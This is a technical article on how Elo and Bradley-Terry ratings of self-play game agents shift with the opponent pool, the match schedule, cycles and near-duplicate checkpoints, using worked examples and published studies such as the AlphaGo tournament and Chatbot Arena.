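# How self-play ratings depend on the pool of opponents

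## How self-play agents are rated

In self-play, a game-playing program learns by playing against copies or past versions of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) credits this method with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. Researchers usually grade the resulting agents with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank human players. They compute these ratings from games within a set of players, so the same agent can get a different rating when the set changes.

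The agent is typically a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It plays a game, receives a reward for winning, and shifts its play towards whatever earned the reward. At intervals the researchers save a copy, called a checkpoint, which no longer learns, so its strength stays the same however many games it plays. The learning agent needs an opponent for every training game, and *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) lists the common choices: the latest version of the agent, the best version so far, or a past version drawn at random. Larger projects train several agents side by side in a training league, a population of current and past agents that play against each other. In Zhang and colleagues' general scheme, each round trains a new agent against members of the population and then adds it to the population. The members' results against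 each other determine how the next round's opponents are chosen.

A self-play agent has no score independent of its opponents. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) contrasts two-player games with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward measures performance directly. In a two-player game, a win rate of 60% means little unless the opponent is known, and an agent playing its own current copy scores about 50% whether it is weak or strong. Human opponents are useful only up to a point, because agents trained far beyond human level "can only really be evaluated against each other", as *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) observes. Some games also lack a rated program to start from. *Impartial Games* (2022), a study of the counter-taking game Nim, had no such program, so it gave each new agent a starting rating of 1000 and matched it against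 every stored agent.

A rating applies to a complete player, which for most board-game programs means a network plus a search that looks ahead through possible moves. The same network checkpoint with two different search budgets therefore counts as two players. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) cites a rating of 3,055 for the bare network of AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's self-taught Go program, and 5,185 for the program with search.

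### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo developed his system for chess. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and FIDE, the international federation, in 1970. Each player i has a rating r_i, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

p(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

If a game allows draws, each draw usually counts as half a win, and p is then the expected score per game.

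| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated player | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

The Elo formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) derives the formula from the model. Each player has a positive strength S, and player i beats player j with probability S_i / (S_i + S_j). A player who wins 75% of the games against another therefore has three times the other's strength. If every player on a ladder beats the player one rung below 75% of the time, the strengths are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The Elo rating r is defined by S = 10^(r/400), so multiplying a player's strength by a fixed factor adds a fixed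 number of points to the rating. Elo chose the scale so that a 200-point lead would correspond to winning roughly 75% of games.

The Elo model gives each player one fixed rating and predicts every result from those ratings. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is rated 100 above C, the model predicts that A will score 76% against C. Real results can differ from this pattern. They can form a cycle, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, or A's advantage over C can be larger or smaller than the other two gaps combined. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the model on eight collections of real results and statistically rejected it on all eight.

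### From results to ratings

Elo's own procedure works game by game. After each game, player i's rating changes by

K × (s − p)

where s is the actual result (1, ½ or 0), p is the result that the formula predicted, and K is a step size, traditionally 16 or 32. With K at 32, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount the other way. Balduzzi and colleagues show that this is gradient descent, a standard optimisation method: every game nudges the two ratings in the direction that would have made the prediction less wrong.

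The procedure suits people, who improve and decline over the years, better than it suits software, and tournament organisers could carry it out with a pocket calculator. Wise considers a player rated 1250 who wins 65% of its games against an opponent also rated 1250. A 65% score corresponds to a gap of about 108 points, so the player's rating should settle near 1358. If the organiser instead applies the classic update to all the games as one batch, the rating rises to 1946 after 40 games and to 8210 after 400, because the update compares the whole batch with a prediction based on the old rating.

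Since checkpoints do not change, researchers can consider all the games at once. The standard method is maximum likelihood: choose the ratings under which the observed results would have been most probable. Let w_ij be the number of times i beat j. The likelihood is the product, over all pairs, of p(i beats j) raised to the power w_ij. To find its peak, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to each rating and set the result to zero. This leaves one equation per player:

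sum over j of w_ij = sum over j of n_ij × p(i beats j)

Here n_ij is the number of games between i and j. The left side is player i's actual total score. The right side is the total the ratings predict for player i, given how many games it played against each opponent. The fitted ratings make the two sides equal for every player.

These equations have no general closed-form solution, so Zermelo's method starts from arbitrary strengths and repeatedly recalculates each player's strength from the others' until the values stop changing. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the equation so that it reaches the same answer in fewer rounds. On simulated tournaments of 1,000 players and 50,000 games, the rearranged version took about 12 rounds, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's.

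Suppose a researcher has three checkpoints from one training run, Early, Middle and Late, and a conventional program, Engine. These four are the pool, the set of players whose games the researcher uses to compute the ratings. The match schedule specifies which members of the pool play each other and how often. Here, Early plays Middle, Middle plays Late, and Late plays Engine, with 100 games per pair and no games between other pairs. Middle scores 76 points against Early, Late scores 64 against Middle, and Engine scores 64 against Late.

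The rating gaps in the table are 200, 100 and 100 points, and they satisfy the equations. For instance, Middle scored 76 points against Early and 36 against Late, and the formula predicts the same total of 112. The ratings also predict results between players who never met. Engine is rated 400 points above Early, so it should score 91% against it. In a chain like this one, each result determines one gap. If the researcher adds the other three pairings, the three gaps have to fit six results, and the ratings become a compromise among them.

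Several widely used systems modify this scheme. BayesElo, described in Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating*, fits ratings to a whole batch of games at once. It also models draws and the advantage of moving first, and is biased towards ratings that are close together. Glicko-2, described in Glickman's *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), tracks the uncertainty of each rating and allows for sudden changes in skill. TrueSkill, which Herbrich, Minka and Graepel introduced in *TrueSkill* for Microsoft's online games, describes each player's skill by the mean and variance of a bell curve, and handles teams and games with more than two sides.

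### What the games leave undetermined

In the example, the results determine only the gaps between ratings. Ratings of 0, 200, 300 and 400 for Early, Middle, Late and Engine predict the same scores as ratings of 2100, 2300, 2400 and 2500. Adding a constant to every rating in a pool changes no predictions, so the analyst must choose the constant by convention. Balduzzi and colleagues make the ratings sum to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that many other linear conditions work equally well, including one that sets a single player's rating to zero.

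An anchor is a player whose rating the researcher fixes in advance to put the other players' ratings on a known scale. If Engine already has a rating of 2500 from elsewhere, using it as the anchor puts Late at 2400, Middle at 2300 and Early at 2100.

Jones made all of these choices explicitly in a study of Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The pool consisted of 2,800 checkpoints from about 200 training runs, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Each pair played 1,024 games, half with each colour, for a total of some 700 million games. Jones used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, as the anchor and set its rating to zero. Only the top-ranking agents played MoHex; Jones rated the other checkpoints relative to it through games within the pool. Zero therefore represents perfect play, so Jones could describe an agent at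 −50 as almost equal to it.

A free constant is harmless as long as the pool has only one. Without the games between Middle and Late, the pool splits into two pairs that never play each other, Early with Middle and Late with Engine, and each pair has its own constant. Late and Engine could both gain 1,000 points, and the ratings would fit every recorded game equally well. Placing both pairs on the same scale requires games between them, because neither an anchor in one pair nor more games within each pair would fix one pair's ratings relative to the other's.

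The schedule also affects how precisely the games can estimate a rating gap, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats the players as points in an electrical network, where two players who play more games against each other are joined by a wire that conducts better. Its bound on the error in an estimated gap grows with the effective resistance between the two players, plus a term that depends on how well connected the whole network is. In a chain, the resistances add up. With the results above, the gap across each link of 100 games has a standard error of about 36 to 41 points, while the 400-point gap between Early and Engine has a standard error of about 65.

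Even a connected pool may have no finite solution. If Engine had won all 100 games against Late, a larger rating gap would always make that score more probable, so Engine's maximum-likelihood rating would grow without limit. The mathematician L. R. Ford found the exact condition for a finite and unique fit in 1957. Han and colleagues restate it using a graph with an arrow for every win, where one must be able to follow the arrows from any player to any other. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives an equivalent version without graphs, which requires that however one divides the players into two groups, somebody in the second has beaten somebody in the first. A self-play run can easily fail this test, since strong late checkpoints may never lose a game to weak early ones.

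The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about the ratings that is combined with the game results in the fit. Newman's prior has the same effect as giving every player two extra games against an imaginary average opponent, one won and one lost. Every player then has at least one win and one loss, so every rating stays finite. The imaginary opponent's rating is fixed, which also determines the free constant.

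The prior matters a good deal when there are few games. After A beats B once, Coulom's program rates the two players +41 and −41. After ten straight wins it rates them +169 and −169, because the evidence of a large gap is stronger. Newman's two imaginary games would give the same pair about +239 and −239 after ten wins, so an undefeated player's rating partly depends on which program the analyst chooses. Newman's prior also produces ratings on a common scale for two groups that have never played each other, but the gap between the groups then depends only on the imaginary games.

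## Why a rating changes when the opponents change

In a maximum-likelihood fit, each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. Written out pair by pair, the same equation shows how the opponents affect a rating. Let n_ij be the number of games between players i and j, p_ij the share of the points that i scored in them, and q_ij the share that the ratings predict. Player i's actual total is the sum of n_ij × p_ij over all opponents j, and its predicted total is the sum of n_ij × q_ij. Subtracting the second from the first gives, for every player i,

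sum over j of n_ij × (p_ij − q_ij) = 0

Each difference p_ij − q_ij is the prediction error for one pairing. The fit makes each player's errors sum to zero when weighted by the number of games in each pairing, but individual errors can be nonzero. The pool determines which errors enter the sum, and the match schedule determines their weights.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the fitted rating gaps don't depend on the pool or the schedule, apart from sampling noise. The true gaps make every error zero, so the errors sum to zero however the schedule weights them. No other gaps satisfy the equations, as long as the schedule connects all the players. Suppose two sets of ratings both satisfied them. The player whose rating rises most from the first set to the second has a higher predicted score against any opponent whose rating rose less, and a lower one against nobody. But its predicted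 total must equal the same actual total in both sets, so all its opponents must have risen by the same amount. The same argument applies to those opponents, and to theirs, until it covers the whole pool, which means the second set is the first plus a constant.

With a finite number of games, the observed scores differ randomly from the true probabilities, which causes random errors in the ratings. Han and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of schedules, even the largest error among the fitted ratings tends to zero as the data grow.

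When results don't fit the Elo model, no set of ratings can remove all the errors, so the fit has to balance them. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that a connected schedule still leads to exactly one set of ratings, up to an additive constant, but that a different schedule can lead to a different set.

### The triangle test

Whether ratings can reproduce a table of win rates depends on the log-odds, log(p_ij/p_ji). In Elo units, this is the gap that the games between i and j imply on their own. Balduzzi and colleagues show that a perfect fit exists if and only if every three players i, j and k satisfy

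log(p_ij/p_ji) + log(p_jk/p_kj) + log(p_ki/p_ik) = 0

If ratings reproduce the log-odds between every pair of players, the triangle condition holds because the differences r_i − r_j, r_j − r_k and r_k − r_i sum to zero. Conversely, if the triangle condition holds, we can construct such ratings by giving one player a rating of zero and every other player its log-odds against that player. The condition then ensures that the difference between any two ratings equals the log-odds between those two players.

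A table of win rates can fail this test in many ways. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n players have n(n − 1)/2 separate win probabilities but only n − 1 rating gaps to explain them, so ten players have 45 probabilities and nine gaps. A cycle always fails the test because its three log-odds all have the same sign. Non-additive results, whose order is consistent but whose gaps do not add up, also fail.

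### Three players without a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time. The order is clearly A, B, C, but the rating gaps don't add up. A 75% score corresponds to a gap of 191 points, so A should be 382 points above C and score 90% against it. A's actual score against C gives a gap of only 191 points, which is 191 too few.

With unlimited games at these win rates, the fitted gaps depend on who plays whom:

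| Games in the fit | A above B | B above C | A above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B only | 191 | – | – |
| All three pairings equally | 131 | 131 | 263 |
| All three, with A–C ten times as often | 101 | 101 | 201 |
| A–B and B–C | 191 | 191 | 382 |
| A–B and A–C | 191 | 0 | 191 |
| A–C and B–C | 0 | 191 | 191 |

When C joins an equal round robin, A's lead over B shrinks from 191 rating points to 131, although neither player has changed and their results against each other are the same. If A still led B by 191 and B led C by 191, the formula would predict a score of 90 for A in 100 games against C, but A scores only 75. The fit therefore moves the ratings closer together until A scores 7 more than predicted against B (75 instead of 68) and 7 less than predicted against C (75 instead of 82), so that the two errors cancel. More games between A and C would give the second error more weight and bring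 the ratings even closer. Adding copies of C to the pool would also change the weights.

The last three rows use just enough pairings to connect the players. Only one path then links any two players, and their rating gap is the sum of the log-odds along it. If A and C have both played only B, A is rated 382 points above C, twice the gap that games between A and C would give. Hamilton and colleagues build their general proof on this. If some triangle fails the test, two paths between the same players have different sums, so schedules built around each path give different rating gaps. Mixtures of the two schedules give a continuous range of ratings. The effect may also explain why ratings sometimes never settle when organisers choose pairings according to the current ratings, because the values at which the ratings would settle change whenever the schedule does.

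Hamilton and colleagues also describe a simple game in which rating gaps don't add up. Three players play rock-paper-scissors without ever choosing paper, and a coin decides the draws. The first player chooses rock 90% of the time, the second 50% and the third 10%. The first then beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. A 70% win rate implies a gap of 147 points, so the two gaps add up to 294, but the first player's 90% win rate against the third implies a gap of 382. The mismatch arises because the win percentages in this game rise in equal steps, which means the log-odds don't. The direct gap is larger than the sum here, whereas it was smaller in the 75% example.

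When results are non-additive, Elo can put players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, study games in which A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. Suppose A scores 55% against each opponent and B scores 95% against C. In a round robin with 100 games per pair, A scores 110 points and B scores 140. Elo then rates B 77 rating points above A, even though A beats both B and C.

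Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair plays equally often, the fitted order is the order of the players' average scores. Elo therefore ranks a pool correctly under such a schedule when each stronger player does at least as well as each weaker one against every opponent. The 75% example meets this condition, but the 55% example does not, because A scores 55% against C while B scores 95%.

An unequal schedule can reverse the order even when the condition holds. Tang and colleagues construct five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, and let only four pairs meet: 1–2, 2–4, 4–5 and 3–5. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never play. Player 3 wins 99% of its games against player 5, which puts it 798 points above player 5. Player 2 wins only 70% of its games against player 4, who is almost level with player 5, so player 2 ends up 154 points above player 5. Elo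 therefore rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2, even though player 2 would win most games between them.

More games would not expose the mistake. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and resampled them to estimate the uncertainty, and the intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart. Such intervals measure the noise in the games played, not how the ratings would change under another schedule.

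### AlphaGo and Zen

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known cycle among game-playing programs. It describes a tournament between several Go programs and stripped-down variants of AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. The value-network player searched ahead and judged positions only with a network that estimates who is winning. The policy-network player did not search, and chose its moves with a network trained to predict human experts' moves. The value-network player won 70% of its games against the policy-network player, the policy-network player won all its games against the commercial program Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network player.

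In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) used this tournament to show how intransitive behaviour can appear when an unrelated program joins a set of AlphaGo versions. This is a problem for self-play ratings because a pool of one program's versions may look orderly and still be a poor guide to how those versions compare against outsiders.

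Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight programs from the tournament, seven variants of AlphaGo and Zen. They also fitted multidimensional Elo, their extension of the system for games with cycles. Its simplest version gives each player a rating r_i and two further numbers, x_i and y_i, and replaces the rating gap r_i − r_j in the prediction with

r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j

Each player's pair (x, y) can be drawn as an arrow, and the added term favours player i over player j when j's arrow points anticlockwise of i's. Three players with equal ratings and arrows spaced evenly around a circle reproduce rock-paper-scissors.

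The table compares the results with both sets of predictions and with those implied by Silver and colleagues' published ratings. Each percentage is the first-named player's score.

| Pairing | Result (95% interval) | Elo, Balduzzi and colleagues | Multidimensional Elo | Elo, Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value network v policy network | 70% (52–84) | 41% | 72% | 69% |
| Policy network v Zen | 100% (65–100) | 67% | 98% | 11% |
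| Value network v Zen | 40% (12–77) | 58% | 46% | 21% |

Balduzzi and colleagues' Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while multidimensional Elo predicts the right one in all three. Over all eight programs, multidimensional Elo cut the overall error (the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and actual win rates) from 0.85 to 0.35. Some of that improvement comes from having more numbers to adjust, since it uses three for each program, or 24 in total, to match only 28 win rates.

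Silver and colleagues rated Zen at 1888, the value-network player at 1655 and the policy-network player at 1517. Balduzzi and colleagues' ratings put the three in the reverse order. Both fits use results from the same tournament, but with different pools and different weights. Balduzzi and colleagues' fit counts every pairing equally, so the order follows the average scores against the other seven programs: 37% for the policy-network player, 31% for the value-network player and 26% for Zen. More than a third of the policy-network player's total comes from its perfect record against Zen, which probably rests on about nine games. Silver and colleagues used Coulom's program, which weights each pairing by its number of games, and their pool included other outside programs. One, a commercial program called Crazy Stone with about the same rating as Zen, beat the policy-network player 92% of the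 time over what must have been more than a hundred games.

The cycle may not be real. The policy-network player's lead over Zen is clear, and the value-network player's lead over the policy-network player is only just statistically significant. The third link, Zen's lead over the value-network player, rests on the value-network player's 40% win rate against Zen. The interval for that rate runs from 12% to 77%, which is what two wins in five games would give. A player with a true 58% chance of winning, as Balduzzi and colleagues' Elo ratings imply, would win two or fewer games out of five about 35% of the time. So the value-network player may be stronger than Zen, in which case there is no cycle.

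The same table contains firmer evidence that the gaps do not add up. The policy-network player scored 8% against Crazy Stone, with an interval of 5% to 14%, and 100% against Zen. The intervals for these two scores imply that Crazy Stone is at least 423 points above Zen. Another variant, which searched using only fast random playouts, scored 5% against Crazy Stone and 6% against Zen, and its intervals imply a gap of at most 352 points. No pair of ratings for Crazy Stone and Zen fits both variants' results, so the gap between them depends on which variant played more of the games.

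### How far real results depart from the model

Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their datasets, which suggests that such misfits are common. For most of the datasets, they divided the games at random into two halves and fitted ratings to the first half. They then tested whether adding those ratings as extra inputs improved a Bradley-Terry fit to the second half. If the model held, any improvement would be due to chance, and the probability of one as large as they found was at most about one in a thousand for every dataset.

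Some of these rejections are weaker than others. The first version of the test did not reject the model for Hearthstone, a card game in which the "players" were 27 types of deck, or for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The test did reject it after Tang and colleagues designed different extra inputs for those datasets. They also ran a check that allows for matchmaking based on past results. It rejected the model for every dataset at one step size, but not for StarCraft or the board game Renju at a smaller one. The model also assumes that strengths never change. Human players improve and decline, so some of the misfit may come from changes that frozen checkpoints do not undergo. With 12.9 million games of Go, a test can also detect departures from the model that are too small to matter.

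*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes to measure how far results depart from Bradley-Terry. For each pair of models with at least three shared opponents, it compared the log-odds from the pair's own votes with the log-odds implied by the votes against those opponents. Under Bradley-Terry, the slope of the first against the second should be 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for different versions of the same model, so direct votes between versions were more lopsided than the votes against shared opponents implied.

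Bakshi and colleagues give the example of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Excluding ties, the larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between the two, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. The Elo gap is 105 points based on the direct votes and 73 based on the results against other models. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so here it distorts the gaps much more than the ranks. Checkpoints from one training run are also versions of one another, so a rating based mainly on games between them could differ in a similar way from one based on outside opponents. However, the study used votes on written answers, so the size of the effect in board games remains an open question.

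Elo can still predict well when its model is wrong. Tang and colleagues had several rating systems predict each game from the games before it. The table compares Elo with a system that is related to multidimensional Elo and gives every player eight numbers. The loss penalizes confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.6931.

| Dataset | Players | Games per player | Elo loss | Eight-number model loss |
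|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 5,000 | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.6109 |
| Chess | 185,000 | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6387 |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6365 |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 |
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5832 |
| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6372 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 |
| Hearthstone | 27 | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6847 |

Plain Elo performs best on five of the eight datasets. It does not on chess and Go, but there TrueSkill, which also gives each player a single skill level, performs better than the richer model. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total loss into two parts. The first is the loss that the best fixed set of ratings would have had, which is large when the model is badly wrong. The second is the extra loss from having to learn those ratings from the games, which grows with the number of quantities to learn.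 With a few dozen games per player, the second part is the larger one, so the simpler system has the lower total loss.

Self-play pools usually have plenty of games. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of simple systems faded once the number of games passed roughly 1,000 times the number of players. One of their densest datasets had 7.9 million simulated games between 888 agents from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, and the richer model predicted those results better than Elo. Jones's Hex study had about 250,000 games for each checkpoint. Elo's good record with human players therefore does not show that it predicts best in a dense pool of checkpoints. How much a richer model would gain depends on how far that pool's results depart from Bradley-Terry. On Chatbot Arena, which is also dense, the departure was too small for the extra numbers to help.

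Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games are mostly transitive but not additive, so their rating system gives each player a strength u and a consistency v, and predicts the result from v_i × v_j × (u_i − u_j). A less consistent player loses more often to weaker opponents and beats stronger ones more often. In the 75% example, giving A, B and C strengths of 382, 0 and −382 and consistencies of ½, 1 and ½ reproduces all three results exactly. When Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the pairings in a collection of game tables, their system predicted the missing results better on average than Elo or multidimensional Elo. The gains were largest in games known for cycles.

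An analysis of human play examined 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive. StarCraft tournaments looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The analysis describes the largest component of the results, so they may also contain smaller cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory (2023)* cites research that found violations of transitivity in human chess.

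Balduzzi and colleagues' statement that Elo is "meaningless" in cyclic games should be read narrowly. It is true of pure rock-paper-scissors, where an equal round robin gives all three strategies the same rating and Elo predicts 50% for games whose outcome is certain. In most of the data that Tang and colleagues examined, a single number per player captures enough of the differences in skill to be useful. But their prediction tests did not measure the effect of the schedule. Each rating system was fitted to games that a particular site or federation had arranged, then tested on more games arranged in the same way. Ratings can predict such games well and still change when the same players meet in different proportions, as the gap between A and B does in the 75% example.

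One remedy is to make the schedule part of the definition of the rating. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) by default defines a model's score as its Bradley-Terry rating when all pairings are equally likely, and its uncertainty estimates remain valid when the Bradley-Terry assumptions fail. This definition amounts to making all the n_ij equal in the fitted condition. Researchers who have results for every pair in the pool can do the same by reweighting them. Two teams that did this with the same pool would get the same ratings, apart from noise. The ratings would still depend on which agents are in the pool, because each new agent adds a term to every other agent's sum.

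## What near-identical agents do to ratings

Even an exact duplicate of an agent already in the pool can change the other agents' ratings. If a researcher adds a copy of player C to an equal round robin, every other player meets C's style of play twice as often. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines a copy as an agent with the same payoff as the original against every opponent. It calls a rating method clone invariant if adding a copy changes no existing rating and gives the copy the same rating as the original, a property Elo lacks.

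Adding a copy of an agent to the pool doesn't distort the ratings when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, because every prediction error is then zero. Games between the agent and its copy have no effect either, because the two have equal ratings and score 50% against each other.

When the model fails, each player's error against C counts twice. A player's rating rises if they score more against C than the ratings predict, and falls if they score less. Players who beat C usually rise and those who lose to C usually fall, but a player who beats C by a smaller margin than predicted falls too.

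### Duplicating one player in a cycle

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. They rate each player by averaging its log-odds of winning against everyone in the pool, counting a zero for itself. The natural logarithm of 99-to-1 odds is about 4.6, so A's entries are 0 for itself, +4.6 against B and −4.6 against C. These average to zero, and so do B's and C's, so all three players have the same rating.

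With a second C in the pool, A's entries are 0, +4.6, −4.6 and −4.6, which average −1.15. B's average is +1.15, and both copies of C stay at zero. One unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points, so A has dropped 200 points and B has risen 200. B is now 400 points above A, although A still beats B in 99 games out of 100.

A maximum-likelihood Elo fit moves the ratings in the same direction but by less. With k copies of C, the pool is symmetrical, so B is as far above C as C is above A. Call this gap x, and let p(x) be the expected score of a player rated x points above the opponent. B's predicted total equals its actual total when

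k × p(x) + p(2x) = 0.99k + 0.01

Solving this equation for different values of k gives the second column of the table. The third column extends Balduzzi and colleagues' average to the same pools.

| Copies of C | B above C, Elo fit | B above C, average log-odds | Elo's predicted score for B against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 90 | 200 | 74% |
| 10 | 368 | 599 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 677 | 775 | over 99.9% |
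| Limit | 798 | 798 | over 99.9% |

B's true score against A is 1% in every row. With two copies of C, B scores 99% against each copy, where the ratings predict 63%, and 1% against A, where they predict 74%. The two surpluses of 36 percentage points cancel the deficit of 73, apart from rounding. As more copies of C are added, the single pairing with A affects the ratings less. In the limit, only the games against C count, and B's 99% score corresponds to a rating lead of 798 points over C.

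The two methods differ because the log-odds average balances log-odds and the Elo fit balances points. With two copies of C, the log-odds average would put B 200 points above each copy and 400 above A. Those gaps predict 243 points for B in 300 games, but B scores only 199, so the Elo fit has to bring the ratings closer together. The methods agree whenever some set of ratings reproduces all the results exactly. Balduzzi and colleagues' appendix repeats the example with 90% win rates and gives Elo ratings of −63 for A and +63 for B. That is close to the exact fit of about 72, whereas the log-odds average would be 95.

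### Copies without a cycle

Copies also distort ratings when the players have a clear order. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each player, the fitted ratings put A 221 points above C and predict that A beats C 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the gap shrinks to about 88 points and the prediction to about 62% (the paper's own figure is 63%). With unlimited copies, the prediction would be 57%, because the fitted gap between A and C would then depend almost entirely on their close games against B.

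A's lead over B also drops from 122 points to 54. A scores 55% against B, below the 67% that the original ratings predict, so each extra B reduces that lead.

Adding copies of an agent can correct a ranking as well as distort it. In the earlier example where A scores 55% against both B and C while B scores 95% against C, Elo wrongly ranks B first. Adding copies of A gives more weight to B's games against A, in which B scores only 45%. A and B have equal ratings when the pool contains seven copies of A, and A is ahead when it contains eight. Adding copies of C has the opposite effect and could eventually put B 477 points above A.

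### How often a run saves checkpoints

Successive checkpoints from one training run are often near-copies of each other, especially once the agent has stopped improving. A run that saves twice as often therefore has about twice the weight in an equal round robin, even if researchers chose how often to save based on disk space. In the 99% cycle, suppose C comes from a run that has levelled off. If the run saved ten checkpoints at that level, B is 368 points above them. If it saved a hundred over the same period, B is 677 points above them.

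The same thing can happen within a single run. Suppose the three players in the earlier 75% example are stages of one run, with A the latest and C the earliest. In an equal round robin with one checkpoint per stage, A leads B by 131 points, as before. With ten checkpoints from stage C, A leads B by 37 points, and with ten from stage A, by 173. A rating curve from these pools would show slow or rapid progress between the same two checkpoints, depending on which stage had the most saved checkpoints.

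Limiting the size of the pool doesn't remove the problem. *Centralized control for multi-agent RL in a complex Real-Time-Strategy game* (2023) describes a pool that drops its oldest checkpoint when a new one arrives, so it holds only recent checkpoints, which are likely to resemble each other. The researchers also tried ranking the pool with TrueSkill to see whether the oldest checkpoints were the weakest, but they could not get the ranking to work across their parallel training jobs. Save frequency can also affect training when past checkpoints serve as opponents, a practice *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes for StarCraft II.

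*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of two-player board games, reports that in preliminary experiments, fixed agents' ratings could change significantly when the set of evaluated agents changed. It also reports that redundant agents can shift ratings even when an anchor is fixed. The paper uses win rates as its main measure.

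Keeping checkpoints out of the pool stops them from affecting each other's ratings. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates each checkpoint of an agent against a frozen set of opponents whose ratings never change. Each checkpoint's rating is fitted without the other checkpoints, so saving more of them doesn't change any rating. Near-copies among the frozen opponents still count in proportion to their number.

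### When ratings decide which agents survive

Population-based training trains many agents at once and replaces the weaker ones with modified copies of the stronger ones. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies can cause problems when Elo guides this process, because an agent's rating rises when the population contains many copies of an agent it beats. Replacement also creates new copies, so the ratings and the population affect each other.

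*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used Elo in this way to train 32 agents to play simulated two-a-side soccer. Once an agent had trained for long enough, the program compared it with another agent chosen at random. If Elo predicted a score below 47% for the first agent, the program replaced its network with the other agent's and copied over about half of the other's training settings, such as the learning rate. It then changed some of the settings at random. A predicted score of 47% corresponds to a gap of only 21 points.

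In the 99% cycle with two copies of C, this rule would wrongly remove A, the only agent that can beat B. A is rated 90 points below the copies of C and 180 below B, so its predicted scores are 37% against C and 26% against B. The program would overwrite A whichever of them it used for the comparison. B beats C 99% of the time, so the program would replace the copies of C next, leaving only copies of B, which A would have beaten 99% of the time.

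The soccer project had some protection against this. Replaced agents kept learning, so copies became less alike, and they could not be replaced again or copied into another agent until a waiting period had passed. The program also chose the players for each match uniformly at random. But cycles probably existed in this game. Among ten teams from earlier training runs, the researchers found three teams, A, B and C, where A avoided defeat in 60% of games against B, B in 71% against C, and C in 65% against A. These figures include draws, so they are weaker evidence of a cycle than win rates would be. Elo ranked B first of the ten and A fifth.

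Choosing opponents by rating can increase the effect of copies. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), which trained agents to play capture the flag, made closely rated agents more likely to meet. An opponent that an agent was expected to beat 90% of the time was about 18 times less likely to be picked than an evenly matched one. If the same rule chose opponents for one-on-one games in the 99% cycle with two copies of C, B's rating would settle about 300 points above C's instead of 90. As B's rating rises, B plays fewer of the games against A that would bring its rating back down.

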